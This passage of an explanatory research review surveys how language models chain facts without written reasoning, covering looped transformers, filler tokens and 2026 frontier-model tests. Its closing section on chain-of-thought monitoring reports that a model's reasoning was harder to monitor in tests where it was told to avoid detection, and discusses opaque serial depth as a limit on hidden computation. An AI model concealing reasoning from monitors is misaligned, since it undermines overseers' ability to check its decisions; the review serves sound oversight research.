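They also found heads specific to each language other than English, with very little overlap between languages. This is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms because they had already removed the heads shared by all five languages, and then kept a head if Patchscopes found the bridge entity at least once in its layer. When they required at least three successes, Llama's sets shrank from 8 heads to 1 for Korean, 11 to 0 for Chinese, 31 to 13 for Japanese and 9 to 0 for Spanish.

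Doubling the output of the general heads also corrected some errors on questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. It corrected 37 to 52% of these errors in Llama and 12 to 35% in Qwen, compared with averages of about 10% and 5% for random heads. The intervention also made 10 to 13% of previously correct answers wrong. The results fit the sequential account, but the heads could equally be selecting among candidates, as in the extraction step of Liu and colleagues.

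### When the facts are in the prompt

The order of the hops is much clearer in a small model that reads both facts in its prompt. Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on prompts with five unrelated chains of two facts each, followed by the starting entity of one chain. At first the model learned to recognise which entities ended a chain and guessed among them. After about 800 training steps, it quickly became almost perfect, and its layers now had separate jobs:

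1. The first layer attaches to each entity a copy of the one that leads to it.
2. The second layer finds the bridge entity by looking for the copy that matches the starting entity.
3. The third layer uses the bridge entity in the same way to find the answer.

Skipping the feed-forward layers hardly changed the results. Attention alone can do both hops here because the model doesn't have to recall any stored facts. The mechanism is therefore weak evidence about the order in which a model chains facts from its weights.

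Llama 2 7B behaved as the small model had early in training: adding one unrelated chain to the prompt halved the probability of the right answer. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with one unrelated chain each, it could ignore up to four. This suggests that it had learned to follow the links, though they inferred this from its answers, not its internal vectors.

### How to separate the two accounts

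Both accounts can explain why the bridge entity often appears before the answer in two-hop questions, why writing out the steps helps, and why moving vectors from late layers to earlier ones corrects some errors. They differ on whether an answer that appears early influences the output and whether that answer depends on the entities before it.

One test would take four-hop questions whose answer seems to appear at layer 4 and remove only that answer from the last token's vector. If the model's output stayed the same, the early answer would be noise or an unused by-product. If the answer's probability fell sharply while the bridge entities remained intact, that would support direct recall.

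A second test would replace one bridge entity at a time. Yao and colleagues did this in their small models by copying vectors from a question whose chain differed at only one hop. In a pretrained model, the sequential account predicts that replacing the first bridge entity will change the later ones and then the answer, and that each later entity will have its effect at deeper layers. The parallel account predicts that the layers for different hops will overlap and that the answer will often stay the same. If both mechanisms exist, as Khandelwal and Pavlick's results suggest, replacing the antonym should change the Spanish translation, while replacing the director should often leave the birth year unchanged.

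## 2025–2026: Reusing layers and other attempts to make composition general

Small transformers trained from scratch fail on a chain whose second fact appeared in training only on its own, never in a chain, because the layers that need this fact never learned to look it up. Researchers have tried to fix this by running the same layers more than once, changing the training data, and feeding the bridge entity back into the early layers. Several of these methods work almost perfectly on invented data, but there is much less evidence from ordinary language.

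### Two loops through the same layers

A looped transformer has one block of layers and applies it several times within a forward pass. If F stands for the whole block and h(r) for the vectors after r loops, then

h(r+1) = F(h(r))

A four-layer block looped twice does as much computation as an eight-layer transformer, with half as many layer weights.

For the earlier question about Ann's boss's doctor, the training data includes the facts that Ann's boss is Ben and that Ben's doctor is Eve, but the fact about the doctor doesn't appear in any training chain.

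1. In the first loop, the block looks up Ann's boss at the position of "boss", so the vector there now stands for Ben. The vector at "doctor" still mainly encodes the relation.
2. In the second loop, both vectors enter the same block again. Attention moves the information about Ben to the position of "doctor", where the block looks up Ben's doctor and finds Eve.

The block learned who Ben's doctor is from the lone fact, so the second loop can use that knowledge. An ordinary eight-layer model would need a second copy of the fact in its upper layers. The looped model can still fail if one loop is not enough to recall a fact, or if the vector for "Ann's boss" doesn't resemble the vector for the word "Ben" closely enough for the block to treat them alike.

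### Facts that training never chained

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on the data used in the grokking experiments. The test had nearly 2,000 questions, each combining two lone facts. A four-layer block run only once failed completely, and so did an ordinary eight-layer model. With two loops, the block learned to answer such questions, and its accuracy levelled off after about 7,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. With four loops, its accuracy levelled off after about 2,000 epochs, which took less time overall even though each epoch required more computation.

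The looped models first memorised their training questions, then learned to answer new questions made of chained facts, and only then those made of lone facts. In the ordinary model, the bridge entity between two lone facts became readable only from about layer 7 of 8, and the answer never became readable. This fits the "hopping too late" explanation, in which the model completes the first hop with too few layers left for the second. In the original grokking experiment, by contrast, layer 5 already encoded the right bridge entity for lone facts.

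Kohli and colleagues also trained looped models on progressively longer chains among 200 entities, adding the next length once accuracy passed 95%. A model that always used six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one that always used eight learned up to 16. A model whose number of loops varied at random between two and eight learned up to 22. An ordinary four-layer model learned only two or three hops.

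The looped models could also answer questions with more hops than any in their training if they ran extra loops at test time. The eight-loop model reached 24 hops this way. Ordinary models with 8, 16 or 24 layers didn't succeed on chains longer than those they had trained on. Yao and colleagues had found that each extra hop required far more training questions, but here 15,000 per length were enough, probably in part because the training began with short chains.

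An earlier version of the data gave better but misleading results. Models trained on up to 40 hops seemed to answer 80-hop questions, but activation patching showed that the answers depended mainly on the last few relations. When several people share a boss, chains from different starting points merge, and after enough hops the starting point hardly matters. In the final version, no two entities lead to the same entity through the same relation, so chains can't merge in this way.

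As the model runs more loops, the right answer's lead over its strongest competitor peaks and then shrinks, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. They reduced the problem by ending the loops once the prediction had nearly stopped changing and the model was confident in it. Training was also sensitive to the starting weights. Five runs of the same five-loop model behaved very differently with the usual random initialization.

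### A bridge entity in the wrong format

Fu and colleagues found that looping alone does not always make a model generalise well. They used two separate groups of 500 invented entities, with 5,000 facts in each. They trained models on all 10,000 facts, but on chained questions about only the first group. After 3,000 epochs, a model with two loops answered 71.1% of new questions about the first group and 8.3% of those about the second. An ordinary model with the same amount of computation scored below 20% on the first group and close to zero on the second.

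The looped model recalled every individual fact within one loop, so poor storage can't explain its failures. After the first loop of a chained question, it also gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 1. But the vector at that point had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the input embedding of the entity's name, where 1 would mean that the two pointed in the same direction.

To test whether this mismatch mattered, Fu and colleagues mixed some of the embedding E(b) of the most probable bridge entity b into the vector h between the loops:

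h′ = (1 − α)h + α · norm(E(b))

With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α around 0.5, accuracy on both groups approached 100% without further training. This is strong evidence that the model had the necessary facts but was failing to recognise the bridge entity. It also fits Shi's experiments on pretrained models, although training the bridge vector to resemble the input embedding didn't help there. That difference makes sense because a pretrained model begins the second hop in its middle layers, whereas a looped model returns to the first layer.

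Fu and colleagues' design, DiscoLoop, builds this correction into the network. After each loop except the last, it calculates the probability of every token and averages the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. It then adds this average to the original vector and passes the sum to the next loop. DiscoLoop reached near-perfect accuracy on both groups, with most of the improvement at around epoch 500. With three hops, it scored about 65% on the second group, while both other designs stayed near zero.

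Fu and colleagues also wrote the facts and questions in simple English, as in "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie". DiscoLoop scored about 95% on the second group, while plain looping did well only on the first. The people were invented and the sentences followed fixed templates, so this shows that the method works with English wording, but not that it works with ordinary text.

Plain looping may have done better for Kohli and colleagues partly because their lone facts involved entities that also appeared in training chains. Their data also contained many more chained questions. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) notes that looped models succeeded with 12.6 chained questions per atomic fact in one experiment and about 6.8 in another, which matches the data of Kohli and colleagues. Fu and colleagues used only one chained question per fact. Nobody has yet separated the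 effects of these two differences.

### Sharing the upper and lower halves

Zhang and colleagues, who had traced the failure to what the upper layers learn, tested looping as a remedy. They made the top four layers of their eight-layer model share weights with the bottom four, which amounts to two loops of a four-layer block. They also tried a Llama-style design and natural-language questions from Wikidata5M, a dataset based on Wikidata. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each combination of chained and lone facts:

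| Model and data | Both chained | Only first lone | Only second lone | Both lone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, symbols | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama style, symbols | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-2 style, natural language | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama style, natural language | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

The ordinary model had scored almost zero on symbols whenever the second fact was lone. Elsewhere the paper gives the shared eight-layer model a somewhat lower score, about 60% when both facts were lone, and reports that deeper shared models did better. The natural-language results are the best evidence that looping can help with real facts, but they come from small models trained for this task.

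Sharing weights also made the two formats more similar. The bridge entity's vector after layer 5 had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the vector for the entity's own name after layer 1, compared with about zero in the ordinary model. On a measure close to the one Fu and colleagues used, the similarity was 0.68, about twice what they had found. Zhang and colleagues used more chained questions per fact, which may have helped align the formats.

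Even good alignment may not extend to facts learned later, which He and colleagues' weight-sharing models couldn't use as second hops.

### How many loops a fact takes

One loop may also be too few to recall a fact. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained an 11-layer block with four or eight loops on invented biographies and tried to read each person's birthplace, employer and other attributes after every loop. Facts became available later when the model had to store more of them. With eight loops, the average amount of readable information reached 95% of its final level after 3.9 loops for 20,000 people and after 6.7 for 100,000.

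If every hop took this long, eight loops would rarely be enough for two hops. But the models were rewarded only for the answer after the last loop, so nothing in training favored recalling facts sooner. When Massoli and colleagues rewarded the answer after every loop and gave each loop its own rescaling step before the output, almost all the information was readable after the first loop in all eight configurations they tested.

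They then examined how models from Kohli and colleagues' experiments follow longer chains. In 20-hop questions, the first ten entities became readable in the order of the chain. The six-loop model often completed several hops in one loop. In ten-hop questions, it had typically identified entities up to the first in the chain by the start of loop 2, the third by the start of loop 3, the fifth by the start of loop 4 and the eighth by the start of loop 5.

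To test whether the model used these entities, the researchers replaced only the part of the vector that identified the latest entity. The replacement came from a question with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations. In 79 to 97% of cases, the final answer changed to the one that followed from the new entity, compared with 10 to 21% for equally large changes in random directions. The new answer almost never appeared before the fifth loop, so the replacement hadn't simply inserted that answer.

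They also used replacements from questions that reached the same entity through different relations, and the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that this model works through the chain in order and represents an entity the same way regardless of which relations led to it. The tests cover only one trained model and invented facts, so they don't settle the dispute about the order of hops in ordinary pretrained models.

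### Keeping the ordinary architecture

The same failure can also disappear without looping. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, left an eight-layer GPT-2-style model unchanged but showed it every atomic fact in a second format, with a placeholder in front:

[placeholder], Ben, doctor → Eve

Here "doctor" is the third token, as in "Ann, boss, doctor", and "Ben" is in the position where the bridge entity would form in a chain. On a small dataset with 200 entities, accuracy on questions that combined two lone facts rose from near zero to 100%, even though no lone fact appeared in a training chain.

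The position alone was not enough. The method failed when only the lone facts appeared in the new format, or when Venuto and Venuto removed all chained questions from training. They suggest that the chained facts connect the new format to what the model has learned about chaining. Their only evidence is accuracy, so the model may have reached the answers another way. With 2,000 entities, learning was slower and still incomplete when training stopped.

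*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* adds something even simpler, examples that map each bridge entity to itself. The share of two-hop questions a model answered correctly closely followed the share of bridge entities that had such an example.

The one-layer network links Ann directly to the answer because of how it scores answers. Each token adds a row of scores for the possible answers. The added examples give Ben's row high scores for both "Ben" and "Eve". Training favours score tables with few independent patterns, so Ann's row, which must have a high score for "Ben", also ends up with a high score for "Eve". When there were more kinds of first relation, stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights restored much of the lost accuracy. They also brought the vectors for "Ann's boss" and "Ben" closer together, which may indicate real chaining.

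Venuto and Venuto adapted these examples to their own data, which had 20 relations at either hop, and removed the chained questions. The model then answered no two-hop questions correctly, so the earlier success seems to depend on simple data.

The identity-bridge study also fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts from TwoHopFact, and some two-hop answers became correct. For those questions, the models became more likely to give the answer even when the prompt left out the first relation, as in "the novel was born in the city of". This suggests a direct link from the novel to the city, though a model might instead take the odd wording to mean the novel's author.

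Zhang and colleagues' other remedy, retraining the upper layers on internal vectors, targets the failure most directly, but it requires a stable vector for every bridge entity. They collected these vectors from training chains, and had to alternate this retraining with ordinary training to preserve the model's other abilities. In a simpler variant, they trained each half of the network separately on the facts' input vectors. Accuracy was high when only the second fact was a lone fact, but just 15% when both were.

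### Writing the bridge entity while reading

In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen2.5, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, to read the question a few tokens at a time. After each group of tokens, a small added component can use vectors from near the top of the network to write a short thought, such as "John Lennon" after the word "Imagine". A second component turns the thought back into vectors and adds them to the next tokens just after the first layer. Information about Lennon can then pass through nearly the whole network again.

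In one two-hop test, the fine-tuning data included the necessary facts. In the other, the researchers selected questions to match what the base model already knew. The table shows accuracy in percent, with speed relative to a written chain of thought in brackets:

| Method | Facts in the fine-tuning data | Facts the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 33.5 (1.9×) | 31.9 (2.0×) |
| Chain of thought | 54.8 (1×) | 43.1 (1×) |
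| Thinking states | 54.9 (1.2×) | 43.1 (1.2×) |

This is a clear practical gain in a pretrained model, but it is not evidence of strictly latent composition, because the model still writes the bridge entity in words. Training also requires examples that mark what to write and where. On school mathematics problems, thinking states scored 42.2%, well below chain of thought's 60.5%. One reason is that the model may commit to a thought before reading what the question asks.

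### Larger models and the cost of looping

Fu and colleagues tested DiscoLoop on ordinary text, training three 440-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for plain looping. The gain is small, and the benchmarks don't measure latent two-hop reasoning separately. Kohli and colleagues cite a study of Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter looped model trained on ordinary text. In that study, the logit lens showed little evidence of latent reasoning, though the lens can miss a bridge entity that a model uses.

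Each loop takes about as much computation as running the block's layers once. The 440-million-parameter models looped a 24-layer block four times, so they used roughly as much computation per token as a 96-layer model. DiscoLoop also has to calculate token probabilities between loops, though averaging the embeddings of only the 128 most probable tokens limited the extra computation. Looping can still save training time. Zhang and colleagues' shared model trained for 87 hours, compared with 263 for the ordinary one, because they trained the shared model for about a third as many steps.

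Massoli and colleagues confirmed that looped and ordinary models with the same number of weights memorise about the same amount. A four-layer block looped twice should therefore hold only about half as many single facts as an eight-layer model. But if an ordinary model needs two copies of each fact to chain it, as the EleutherAI measurements suggest, the eight-layer model uses much of its extra capacity for the second copies.

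## 2026: Frontier models answering chained questions without written steps

While researchers tested looping mainly on invented facts, the largest commercial models became much better at chaining real facts without writing out intermediate steps. Most of the evidence comes from outsiders who could measure how often the models answered correctly but couldn't look inside them to see how they reached their answers.

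### Facts chained through numbers

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the test on which Gemini 3 Pro scored the 60% mentioned earlier. Its questions use numbers to connect unrelated subjects. One question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

Each chain starts with a whole-number fact, such as an element's atomic number or how many representatives a US state sends to Congress. A template then uses the number to specify another fact, such as which state joined the union in that position or who won a prize in the year 1900 plus that number. Another template can add a third hop by asking for the state's motto or the day of the month on which the prizewinner was born. One three-hop question starts from the number of representatives from Texas, which is 38. The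 model then has to work out that Enrico Fermi won the 1938 Nobel Prize in Physics and was born on the 29th of the month.

Hardly any text would mention Tesla's age at death together with radon, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the pair. Greenblatt also chose templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. He left out phrases that a model might treat as a name, such as "17th US president". A few shortcuts may remain. For example, one two-hop question asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the union, and a reference table could list a state's motto and its order of admission in the same row.

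Lack of knowledge can explain only a few of the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing.

### How the test prevents written reasoning

Greenblatt usually showed the model ten solved examples first. The model had to begin its reply with the answer, and Greenblatt counted nearly any other opening as an error.

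Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the beginning of its reply, showed it 20 examples, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The requests went through OpenRouter, a service that relays them to the developer, so Gemini might sometimes have reasoned without the text reaching Greenblatt. He put the probability that this had greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Gemini also scored near chance on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made much easier.

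### Two hops, three hops and filler

The best scores came from prompts with filler tokens, extra tokens that contain no information about the question. Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. These were the same every time, so they couldn't spell out an intermediate answer. But each one adds a position with its own vector at every layer, where the network can process the question further before it answers.

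| | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. Progress since then has been uneven, with Opus 4 doing better than the newer Opus 4.5. All the models scored at or near chance on four hops. If the fourth hop had lowered Gemini's accuracy as much as the third did, Gemini would have answered about 19% of the four-hop questions correctly. The fourth hop therefore seems to have been especially difficult, although the longer questions may also have used harder facts.

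Many of these chains require the model to work out a year and then name a prizewinner from that year. The best models of 2024 almost always failed this kind of question in SOCRATES. The two tests use different questions and prompts, but the difference in scores is large enough to suggest real progress.

The percentages depend heavily on which facts the questions use. On a set of two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners.

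Models did better at adding the answers to several independent questions, which they could recall at the same time, than at answering chains with the same number of facts, though the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. He also gave Opus 4.5 tables with all the facts for each hop, and repeated the tables and the question. It then correctly answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The model could follow a long chain when it only had to match entries in the prompt, so much of its difficulty came from recalling facts from its weights in sequence.

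Repeating the question helped about as much as adding filler. One likely reason is that the model can use the whole question from the start of the second copy.

### What happens over the filler

Greenblatt's results don't show what the models do with the extra positions. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied the internal workings of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They say that in earlier work by Lanham and colleagues, commercial models gained nothing when dots replaced their written reasoning. Later models therefore seem to have developed the ability to use filler without special training for it.

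The task closest to a two-hop question, of the four tested, asks for a letter in the name of something the question describes but doesn't name, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Filler raised accuracy on this task from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek and from 69% to 75% for Kimi. On chains of equations whose values were all in the prompt, it raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61%. Dots, numbers and letters in order gave similar gains, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, since the model's computation at those positions can't use the question.

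Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to study a task that requires recalling two facts and adding them, such as summing the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. They found the first number in the early filler positions and the second in later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

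The two numbers are independent, so this task doesn't test whether the model can use the result of one look-up to start another, but the equations do form a chain. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers as without it, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler computation thus looked more like an ordinary forward pass using more positions than like a silent chain of thought.

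To test whether the model used these values, the researchers copied the stored attention data at the filler positions from one question into another. For the task of adding a given number to one recalled fact, they paired questions that had the same number but different facts. With 100 dots, the typical rank of the other question's answer among all tokens rose from 96th to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore affect the answer but don't fully determine it. In the chains of equations, copying the data changed the answer in 35% of cases but produced the other question's answer in only 6%.

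Brauer and colleagues also recovered the hidden values without knowing them beforehand. They gave the tokens that stood out at the filler positions to another language model to interpret. The best interpreting model recovered 82 to 94% of the values. The tasks have short, clearly separate steps, so the method may work less well on vaguer reasoning.

### The outcome of Gao's questions

Greenblatt also tested models on Leo Gao's two questions from 2023. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave the right sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. Opus 4.5 needed no worked examples or repetition, which matters because Gao's rules exclude examples of similar questions.

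On the harder question, which asks for an element instead of a number, Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts.

Luck can affect a model's result on a single question, so Greenblatt wrote many more of each kind. On sums of an atomic number and an age at death, Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.5% and Opus 4.5 scored 85.1%. Both scores fall between the 70% and 96% marks from the discussion of Gao's question. On the harder kind, they scored 36.0% and 7.3%, respectively. The gap between the two kinds again suggests that recalling facts side by side is much easier than using a computed result to look up another fact.

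Greenblatt concluded that both questions should resolve to "yes". But according to Rohan Subramani, who was testing a newer model at the time, one of the two prediction markets was still open in September 2026, with the probability at 68%.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Early results suggested that, without written steps, it could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about half an hour. Subramani suspected that Astra had seen those problems in training, so he made up new multi-hop questions and used them to compare Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

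He wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on both models, for 540 answers per model. He instructed the models to "emit the final answer on your very first token". He believed Astra complied because OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer, the replies contained no reasoning, and Astra sometimes failed the hardest questions, which would be less likely if it were using hidden reasoning.

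Four of the prompts are versions of one question, each starting further back in the chain. The shortest requires the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and find the element with that atomic number. The second identifies Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, the third identifies the Danube only as the longest river through Ulm, and the fourth identifies Ulm only as Einstein's birthplace.

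| The question starts from | Astra | Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy fell as the chain got longer, as one would expect if it was working through the steps. But most surnames have between four and ten letters, so there are only a few plausible elements to guess from, and the 20% in the last row could be little better than guessing. A fixed guess can't explain the whole pattern, because the four versions have the same answer and the guess would get the same score in every row.

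Another of Subramani's prompts asks for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the first three letters of the grain used to make sake. Astra answered correctly every time, and Sol never did. When the prompt identified the drink only through a description of Japan's flag, Astra was still right every time, while Sol was right once in 20 attempts. Neither model could decode a message in a cipher from a single example.

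Subramani put Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one fact is somewhat rare, compared with two to three for Sol. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, which makes the difference convincing. The hop counts are much less certain, because they include steps such as counting letters, which aren't fact look-ups, and Subramani warned that the labels in his charts might be off by one. Running a prompt 50 times gives a good estimate for that prompt but not for other questions, and several of the 24 are variants of each other. He described the study as a way to build intuition and suggested that someone repeat it more systematically.

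### Whether looping explains the gain

According to Fortune (2026), the technology publication The Information first reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means running layers more than once. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised the article for alarming safety researchers and said OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

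OpenAI hasn't published the design. The training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and reinforcement learning but not the architecture. The article on Astra's recurrence contains a guess, based on Pachocki's statement, that the model uses three or four loops.

Subramani came to think that looping helps a lot with this kind of reasoning, even if the total depth has at most doubled. A looped model gets several chances to recall facts stored in its early layers, and it can carry a whole vector back to those layers, whereas a written step carries only one token at a time. The experiments with small models support this, since looping often let them use facts as a second hop when an ordinary model of the same depth could not.

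However, Astra and Sol probably differ in many other ways, including training data and size. Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the change to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence. He finds this explanation unsatisfying because it lacks a mechanism. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger model could also need fewer written steps. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-4 shows how much models had already improved before Astra.

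Some evidence also suggests that Astra improved at more than recalling stored facts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up to a larger study, reports results on a test that supplies the facts in the prompt and requires up to ten hops. Astra answered every question correctly, while the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Extra chances to recall facts from early layers can't explain that gain, though extra depth might.

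OpenAI could settle much of this by running Astra with different numbers of loops, or by training an ordinary model of the same depth on the same data, but outsiders can't do either.

### Measuring the ability in minutes

A more general way to measure reasoning without written steps is to ask how long the same tasks take people. In June 2026, Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, presented such a measure with a larger group of co-authors. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that include mathematics, coding and general knowledge. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates its success rate to the time t that a person needs. In simplified form,

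P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here s determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Horizons have doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since GPT-4 have come from reasoning that models write out.

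The estimates are rough. Some human times were measured, but Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of them. The interval for GPT-5.5 runs from less than one minute to about an hour. Only one benchmark in the main short-answer set consists of tasks that usually take people more than half an hour.

Astra made the last problem worse by scoring at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the September follow-up. Because it failed so few tasks, its fitted horizon was two and a half hours. The researchers thought this was far too high, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which reduced the horizon to 19 minutes. Overall, they estimated 15 to 40 minutes, well above the trend, which had put models at about seven minutes by 2028. The UK AI Security Institute also found a large jump on mathematics problems. According to a Chinese news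 report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about six minutes for earlier models.

Filler still helps Astra. Counting to 500 raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points from 77%.

These times can't be converted into a number of hops. With the imaginary benchmarks included, the fitted curve predicts that Astra would succeed on nearly 80% of tasks that take people two minutes. Subramani thinks that someone who knew all the facts could answer any of his factual questions in less than two minutes, yet Astra was right only 20% of the time on the version that starts from Einstein. For a model that can't write out its steps, chaining facts seems unusually hard compared with mathematics or other tasks that take people the same time.

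The time horizons allow a rough check on whether a modest increase in depth could matter so much. According to the article on Astra's recurrence, tests of open models suggested that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the horizon, though the researchers had little confidence in the exact number. By that rule, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, raising GPT-5.5's from three minutes to about 19. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.5, and repeated layers probably help less than new ones, according to the article.

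### Reading a model's written reasoning

Developers commonly have a person or another model read an AI system's chain of thought to check for misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, describes this monitoring as a useful but imperfect form of oversight. Monitoring works best on tasks that a model can't do without writing out the steps. As models learn to do more in their forward passes, the chain of thought can leave out more of the reasoning behind a decision.

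Frontier models already seem to be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, though the evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection. In a UK AI Security Institute report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

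A model that can reason silently isn't necessarily concealing anything. Ward and colleagues stress that they measure how much reasoning a model could do without writing, not how much it does in normal use. They think three minutes' worth might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction, but probably not for complex long-term planning. It's unclear how many hops a worrying decision would take, but Greenblatt expects the facts involved to be more closely related than those in his questions, which would make them easier to combine.

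Opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without writing anything readable, approaches the problem from the model's design instead of its test scores. Redwood Research has proposed a detailed version that developers could calculate before training a model and then publish. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, vectors of width D and a text of T tokens, it is roughly

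depth = L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, vectors with 1,600 entries and a maximum text of 1,024 tokens, so its depth is 48 × (44 + 10 + 17), or 3,408 steps. Running all its layers twice would double that figure. Doubling the length of the text would add only 48 steps, because the tokens go through each layer side by side.

Filler tokens therefore add almost no depth, even though they nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three hops. The measure gives an upper bound on the length of a hidden chain of steps, but it doesn't show how well a model uses those steps. Redwood Research recommends publishing the measure alongside tests of what models can do without written steps.

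By its calculation, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Designs that pass vectors instead of words from one reasoning step to the next could far exceed this, because their depth grows with every step. Pachocki's comparison doesn't give a figure for Astra, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth either.
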